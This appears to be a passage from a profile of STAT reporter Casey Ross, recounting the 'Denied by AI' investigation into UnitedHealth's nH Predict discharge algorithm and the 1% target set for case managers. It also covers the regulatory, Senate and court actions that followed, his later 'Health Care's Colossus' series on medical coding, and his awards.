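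The reporting also developed STAT's other charge, which doesn't depend on the first, that managers enforced the prediction over clinical judgment. Several of the former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and one supported it because most people want to go home and are less likely to pick up an infection there. They objected to how it was used after Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, took over NaviHealth in 2020. They said the predicted discharge date went from a guide to a target, and managers asked whether staff who kept departing from it needed retraining. Walter's case suggests the change was less sharp than they described, since a NaviHealth doctor was already citing the algorithm against a patient in 2019.

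The article's main patient was Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. His wife, Gloria, said that NaviHealth phoned her with a discharge date before the nursing home's clinical staff had evaluated him. The company said its policy was to run the algorithm after that evaluation. NaviHealth later dropped the date, then issued three denials in quick succession. She won two appeals and lost the third. Her husband came home with a fever and returned to the hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. Nobody can say whether a few more days in the nursing home would have prevented the infection, but staff there might have caught it sooner.

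### The 1% target

The November 14 article has the strongest evidence in the series, because it describes written performance goals. In 2022 NaviHealth told case managers to keep patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's total. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, the old goal allowed them up to 103 days and the new one fewer than 101.

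That leaves almost no room for bad luck. Suppose one of the ten catches pneumonia and needs five extra days. The case manager is now four days over and can meet the goal only if other patients leave early. Having more patients helps only somewhat. If the predictions are right on average, but individual patients typically need five days more or less than predicted, chance alone would typically move the total for 400 patients with 4,000 allotted days by about 100 days (5 × √400). The goal allows 40, so a conscientious case manager would miss it about a third of the time even if the algorithm had no bias.

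The 2022 and 2023 goals may not be directly comparable. The 2023 goal explicitly counted "short stays", in which patients soon went back to the hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Every short stay lowers the total, so if the 2022 goal excluded them, the difference in percentages slightly overstates how much tighter the 2023 goal was.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom NaviHealth had fired that spring, said on the record that her supervisors held her to the 3% goal and then to the 1% goal. NaviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account of the numbers matches the documents, though as a fired employee she may have had a grievance. Two other former case managers, who stayed anonymous because they feared professional and legal consequences,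 described the same pressure. Lynch also recalled a manager telling her to ask whether a nursing home had taught a 78-year-old man with a bad knee to "butt bump" up and down his stairs. That story is a poor example of an improper denial, since Lynch herself said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay.

Ross and Herman also watched a case manager at work, according to Weissmann. The patient was a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, and the software predicted he would need 17 days of care. The case manager doubted the prediction but had 27 patients and had recently had 40. Challenging a prediction takes time, so a heavy caseload would have made that harder even without a target.

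A training document told staff that if a nursing home thought a patient could not safely leave, they should reply that the projection was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could do that, but it puts the burden of proof on the nursing home.

UnitedHealth said it was "false" that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It did not dispute that the 1% target existed. A spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The company also says that only medical directors can deny coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. UnitedHealth Group repeated this in its 2026 filing.

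Even if all of that is true, it leaves out the case managers' role. The company itself says they can approve more days without asking a doctor. A case manager who is over the target has a reason to approve fewer extensions and refer more patients to a medical director, who can deny coverage. That pressure can therefore increase denials even if no medical director looks at the algorithm. Whether nH Predict determined coverage is still undecided. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that question for later in the case.

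The presentation that set out the target for staff also showed that the case managers it covered were within 1% early in 2023 but exceeded that margin in the summer. Patients did sometimes stay longer than the algorithm projected, so the article's phrase "in lockstep" describes the target better than the results.

UnitedHealth would not disclose how much NaviHealth saved it, so the reporters estimated the savings from the company's Medicare Advantage enrollment, average nursing costs and national rates of use. Their figure was several hundred million dollars a year, which they called conservative, but they did not publish the calculation. A 2022 paper by Optum executives, who had an incentive to make NaviHealth look effective, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. The size of STAT's estimate is plausible, but it doesn't separate savings on unnecessary days of care,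 which Medicare Advantage is supposed to find, from savings on days that patients needed.

The November article, which Ross co-wrote with Herman, also contains the clearest statement on AI risk published under Ross's name. Some technology leaders, they wrote, had "warned apocalyptically" that sentient AI systems could drive humans to extinction, but in health care "less sophisticated technology is already threatening basic human safety." Their point was that software can endanger people without being very intelligent if an institution gives it enough authority and patients can't question it. The word "apocalyptically" hints at skepticism about the extinction warnings, but they did not argue that the warnings were wrong.

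Ross has made similar points on his own. He told The Journalist's Resource that reporters should ask where a tool's data comes from and whether employees have to give up their own judgment to follow it. He told McCarty Carino that a person makes bad decisions case by case, whereas an algorithm can repeat them for 20 million people. STAT put the number at more than 15 million, which included everyone enrolled in plans that used NaviHealth. Most of them would not have been in a nursing home at the time.

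### Rules for getting in

The first three articles were mostly about patients whom NaviHealth wanted to move out. The last, published on December 28 with Herman's name first, was about patients who were never admitted. Internal documents listed the kinds of prior authorization request that frontline staff had to send to a medical director. They included requests from most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, from patients whose dementia limited their ability to benefit from therapy, and from patients with wounds. A woman who broke her hip at home might get daily therapy in a nursing home, but if she already lived in one, her request would usually need this extra review.

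NaviHealth said it sent these cases to doctors because they were complex, and a referral is not itself a denial. But a current employee and a former employee who had worked on the reviews both said the doctors nearly always refused them. Neither knew the actual rate. NaviHealth rejected their description but said it didn't know the rate either. Senate investigators later found that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS had together denied about a quarter of post-acute requests in 2022, according to AHCJ, but that figure covers requests of every kind. A refusal was not always final. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, found NaviHealth's physicians adversarial but said he often persuaded them to approve his patients.

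NaviHealth confirmed that it had lifted the restrictions in November. It said the change came from an internal review, not federal scrutiny, although auditors were due to start examining insurers' denials in January. The Journalist's Resource repeated STAT's claim that the companies had acknowledged its reporting was true. The companies had confirmed some important facts, but UnitedHealth never accepted the central accusation.

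UnitedHealth Group later came close to confirming one disputed detail from STAT's sources. A current and a former employee told the reporters that NaviHealth had also used nH Predict to screen prior authorization requests, and the current employee said this had stopped in the summer of 2023. Asked about this in December, NaviHealth said only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In the 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group said that case managers had not used nH Predict for any part of their prior authorization reviews "since May 2023", which implies that they had used it before.

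## Official action, lawsuits, later reporting and awards

"Denied by AI" was a finalist for the Goldsmith Prize, an award for investigative reporting. Goldsmith Awards wrote that the articles led regulators to adopt new rules and open investigations, and that they "triggered" two or more class actions. The lawsuits and most of the investigations came after the reporting began, but the main new rule was well under way before STAT published the first article.

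### Rules and audits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed limits on insurers' own coverage criteria on December 14, 2022, three months before the first article. In its fact sheet, *Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2022), CMS cited complaints about prior authorization, recommendations from the health department's inspector general, and about 4,000 responses to a July 2022 request for information. Ross and Herman mentioned the proposal in their March article. They had found some of their early leads in the public comments on it, so there is clearer evidence that the proposal helped the series than that the series helped bring about the rule.

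CMS finalized the rule on April 5, 2023, 23 days after that article. It requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow the same coverage policies as traditional Medicare. Plans may write their own criteria only where those policies are not fully established, and those criteria must be public and based on current evidence (CMS, 2023). A plan's approval of a course of treatment must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary.

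If a plan stopped paying for a nursing home on day 17 and gave as its reason that similar patients had left by then, it would be breaking the rule, because Medicare has no such standard. But NaviHealth maintained that its doctors applied Medicare's criteria and that the prediction was only a guide. Settling that dispute required examining how insurers were making their decisions.

In October 2023, after two of the four articles had appeared, CMS told insurers in a memo that it would ask how they complied with the coverage rules and how they used technology, with audits to begin in January 2024, according to AHCJ. The series is much more likely to have influenced this memo than to have influenced the April rule, because the timing fits and CMS's summaries of the rule don't mention algorithms. Roush (2025), in *STAT wins NYFWA award*, also credited the series with prompting an internal CMS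 probe and with later guidance and proposed limits on AI. Hospitals and nursing homes were complaining to the agency too, so STAT was probably one influence among several.

Rick Berke, STAT's executive editor, claimed in a note published by Talking Biz News that STAT's reporting had effects "even inside UnitedHealth." The most likely example is the lifting of NaviHealth's restrictions on nursing-home admissions, though this happened about a month before STAT published its article on them.

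### The Senate's figures

In spring 2023 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began investigating barriers to care for Medicare Advantage members. It requested data from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the owner of Aetna, which together insured nearly 60% of those members. Subcommittee staff reviewed more than 280,000 documents, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*. At a hearing that May, senators told insurers that they could not rely on algorithms to deny needed care.

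The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, published the 54-page report *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) on October 17, 2024. It cited Ross and Herman's work at least ten times. Besides the combined denial rate of about a quarter for 2022, the report covered UnitedHealthcare's own rate, which rose every year as the insurer automated the process, according to Axios (2024). The rate more than doubled after the insurer began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

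Senate staff based the report's denial rates on the insurers' own records, so those rates are independent of STAT, which had never had such figures. Other parts of the report relied on STAT's articles.

The figures still don't show that software caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare could have tightened its policies in the same years, or told staff to send more requests to doctors who usually refused them, which is roughly what STAT's sources described. The figures also cover requests to begin care, while nH Predict mainly estimated how long care should last. They therefore support the last article in the series better than the first, which was about patients whose coverage ended too soon.

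Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, later wrote to all three insurers about two new reports from the health department's inspector general. In their letter to Humana, which Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they said those reports "closely track" the 2024 findings. By November 2025 the subcommittee was conducting a second inquiry, according to Roush.

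### The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Relatives of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth on November 14, 2023, the day STAT published its article on the 1% target. Their lawyers must have started work earlier, when only the March and July articles were out. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* described the suit as following STAT's investigation, which is safer than saying the investigation triggered it. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faced a similar suit in December.

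The best-known claim in the UnitedHealth suit is that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. The claim was still circulating in September 2026, when Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that a "BREAKING" post about it concerned a case nearly three years old. The plaintiffs base the figure on their claim that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90% of the time, but that doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong. If an insurer denies 1,000 patients, ten appeal and nine win, the success rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990 denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs suing Humana use the same figure, and UnitedHealth has responded that the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

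Both insurers tried to get the cases dismissed. Patients normally have to take a Medicare dispute through every level of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. On February 13, 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused the UnitedHealth plaintiffs from this requirement (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). They alleged that the insurer issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no case could reach a court. STAT had reported something like these repeated denials in the case of Gary Bent, whose wife fought three in quick succession.

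Federal law overrides most state laws on Medicare Advantage, so the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The other two concern UnitedHealth's contract with its members, in which the company promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. The case now depends on who or what made those decisions, which is also the central question in STAT's series. The judge did not decide that question, because on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

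The judge also recorded that UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2026 filing, which describes case managers using the tool to decide when to review a patient. The judge may have been shortening a narrower claim, that UnitedHealth did not use the tool to decide coverage. UnitedHealth's Optum division makes that claim, according to ArentFox Schiff.

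Humana argued that its members had not finished their appeals, that they should have sued the health secretary instead, and that federal law barred their claims. In the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on August 15, the judge let part of the case continue, for a different reason from the one in Minnesota. The judge read the contract claims as about the service Humana had sold. Members said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment but got one made by AI. They could prove this without showing that any particular denial was wrong, so they didn't have to finish their appeals first.

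That reasoning could make the Humana case much larger. The contract claims are on behalf of everyone who bought one of its Medicare Advantage plans, including people who never asked for post-acute care. Claims of fraud and unjust enrichment also survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The unjust enrichment claim in Minnesota did not survive.

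On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many records, some from as early as January 2017. They include documents analyzing nH Predict, projected savings from the NaviHealth purchase, and the pay and performance reviews of case managers and medical directors. UnitedHealth objected that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant because nH Predict was not yet in use. That date can only apply to UnitedHealth's own plans, since in June 2019 NaviHealth was already citing a prediction against Frances Walter, who was covered by another insurer. The judge wanted the older records as a baseline and cited the Senate's finding that denials had more than doubled.

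This was one of the series' clearer effects. Senate staff drew on STAT's reporting, and a judge then used their report to justify opening the company's files. The files could show what Ross and Herman couldn't find out, such as how much NaviHealth saved and whether it ever tested its predictions. But ArentFox Schiff notes that the material will not be public, so readers may learn what it contains only if it comes up in filings or at trial.

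UnitedHealth Group denied nearly everything in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, and said that a class action would not be appropriate. It admitted that Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, had a fractured leg and ankle and that his plan did not cover the services he received after its denial. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In the Humana case, the Kentucky court's July 2026 order set a deadline of October 15, 2026, for the plaintiffs to ask for class status and gave Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond.

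### "Health Care's Colossus"

Ross's next long investigation of UnitedHealth, "Health Care's Colossus", was chiefly about corporate power and had little to do with AI. He reported it with Herman, Tara Bannow and Lizzy Lawrence, and STAT published its eight parts between July 2024 and August 2025. Bannow had noticed UnitedHealth buying up doctors' practices and surgery centers, and Ross had learned from working on "Denied by AI" how many parts of health care the company was involved in. He told the Reynolds Center that it could "stand on both sides of transactions" (*STAT reporters reveal how UnitedHealth's consolidation harms patients and doctors*, 2025).

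The reporters began by interviewing doctors at UnitedHealth's clinics about what changed after the company took over. After a few months, they realized that many of the doctors were complaining about medical coding, the system for recording each patient's conditions. Bannow was struck that doctors in Oregon and New Jersey described the same practices, which makes it hard to blame a single clinic or manager.

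Coding affects revenue because Medicare pays a private plan more when its members' records show more serious illness. Each member has a risk score, with 1.0 as the average, and most serious diagnoses raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payment for an average member is $12,000 a year. If a doctor records artery disease and the woman's score rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the plan receives $15,600, an extra $3,600, even if she needs no treatment. Recording a disease she really has is legitimate, and a plan with sicker members does need more money. The trouble is that a company that owns both the plan and the clinic profits from the diagnosis and has power over the doctor who makes it. "If you control the physicians, you can control the coding", Herman told AHCJ.

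The second article, in August 2024, was about a screening program that used QuantaFlo, a test for artery disease. Lawrence, who covered medical devices, joined the team after a tip about it. She said that quite a few doctors doubted the test had real medical value but could see what it was worth to UnitedHealth. In April 2025 Lawrence reported that the test's maker, Semler Scientific, had offered to pay the Justice Department nearly $30 million to settle fraud claims. The offer came from the manufacturer and isn't an admission, but it suggests that the reporters had picked a serious problem.

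A fall 2024 report by the health department's inspector general supported the wider argument about coding. According to the report, 20 companies brought in at least $6 billion in 2023 from health assessments of Medicare Advantage members and related chart reviews. The inspector general said UnitedHealth "stood out from its peers", especially for assessments in patients' homes.

In October 2024 the team reported that UnitedHealth was pressuring doctors with $10,000 bonuses and a leaderboard that ranked them. Other installments covered the company's takeover of a Connecticut medical group and the higher rates it paid to its own practices. The sixth and seventh parts mostly covered reactions, first from lawmakers who wanted to curb the company's growth and then from angry customers after the killing of its executive Brian Thompson. The last part examined how UnitedHealth's research shaped the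 evidence on Medicare Advantage.

Doctors were afraid to be named, so the reporters looked for retired ones, who had less to lose. They used anonymous sources only when other people could back them up. Ross said he wanted a "critical mass of sources saying the same thing" before relying on them for an important claim. One source gave the team a cache of emails and figures comparing doctors.

According to the reporters, UnitedHealth sent pages of legal threats before each article and alleged defamation afterward. The reporters reviewed the letters with STAT's lawyer to see whether anything needed to change. Ross called the threats an attempt at intimidation and told The Reynolds Center that the company "could never point to any inaccuracies". This is Ross's account, but UnitedHealth had good reason to publicize any serious mistake.

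### Other reporting since 2025

Ross continued to cover UnitedHealth outside the series. In June 2025 he wrote about an internal document, emailed to him by mistake, that showed how executives planned to play down complaints at a shareholder meeting. In August he and John Wilkerson reported that conservative influencers were defending Medicare Advantage in language sometimes almost identical to that of a dark money group, one that doesn't disclose its donors.

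He also wrote about AI, on a smaller scale. In April 2025 he compared President Biden's and President Trump's instructions to federal agencies on using it. Both called for civil rights protections, but Trump's omitted the words "bias" and "diverse", which Biden's had used often. The same month he broke the news that the Mayo Clinic had hired Micky Tripathi, a former Biden administration official, to oversee its use of AI.

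His largest project that fall was an examination of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s time as health secretary. STAT published it on November 18, 2025, and wrote in the headline that Kennedy was "steamrolling science". When Ross shared it on Bluesky, he compared Kennedy's record with three promises Kennedy had made: to pursue gold-standard science, preserve access to vaccines and make policy openly. Ross had reported on IBM and Epic in a similar way, comparing what they promised with what they delivered.

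### Awards at STAT

| Work | Won | Finalist or runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | SABEW award, 2017 | |
| "Denied by AI" | Batten Medal; NIHCM award for general and investigative reporting; Online News Association award for technology reporting by a medium-sized newsroom; New York Financial Writers' Association Impact Award, 2025 | Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting, 2024; Goldsmith Prize; Selden Ring Award; IRE Awards; SABEW awards; second place in AHCJ's 2023 awards |
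| "Health Care's Colossus" | George Polk Award for medical reporting, 2024; Edward R. Murrow Award, 2025; Barlett & Steele silver award, 2025 | Scripps Howard award for national and international investigative reporting, 2025 |

Ross shared the bylines on all three projects, so none of these honors was for him alone. Some, including the SABEW award and the financial writers' prize, formally went to the newsroom. STAT has also won awards unrelated to Ross, including two earlier Polks and four national Murrow awards in 2025.

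In April 2025 Ross thanked the organizers of the Scripps Howard awards for naming "Colossus" a finalist. In June he linked to their list of winners and thanked them for "honoring" the series, but he did not say that it had won.

Prize citations are weak evidence of what a series achieved, since newsrooms often supply the descriptions. The Online Journalism Awards' description of "Denied by AI" refers to STAT as "us". The financial writers' Impact Award is more relevant because its jurors look for measurable effects and can consider work several years after publication. They honored "Denied by AI" in November 2025, after the Senate report had come out and both lawsuits had survived motions to dismiss.
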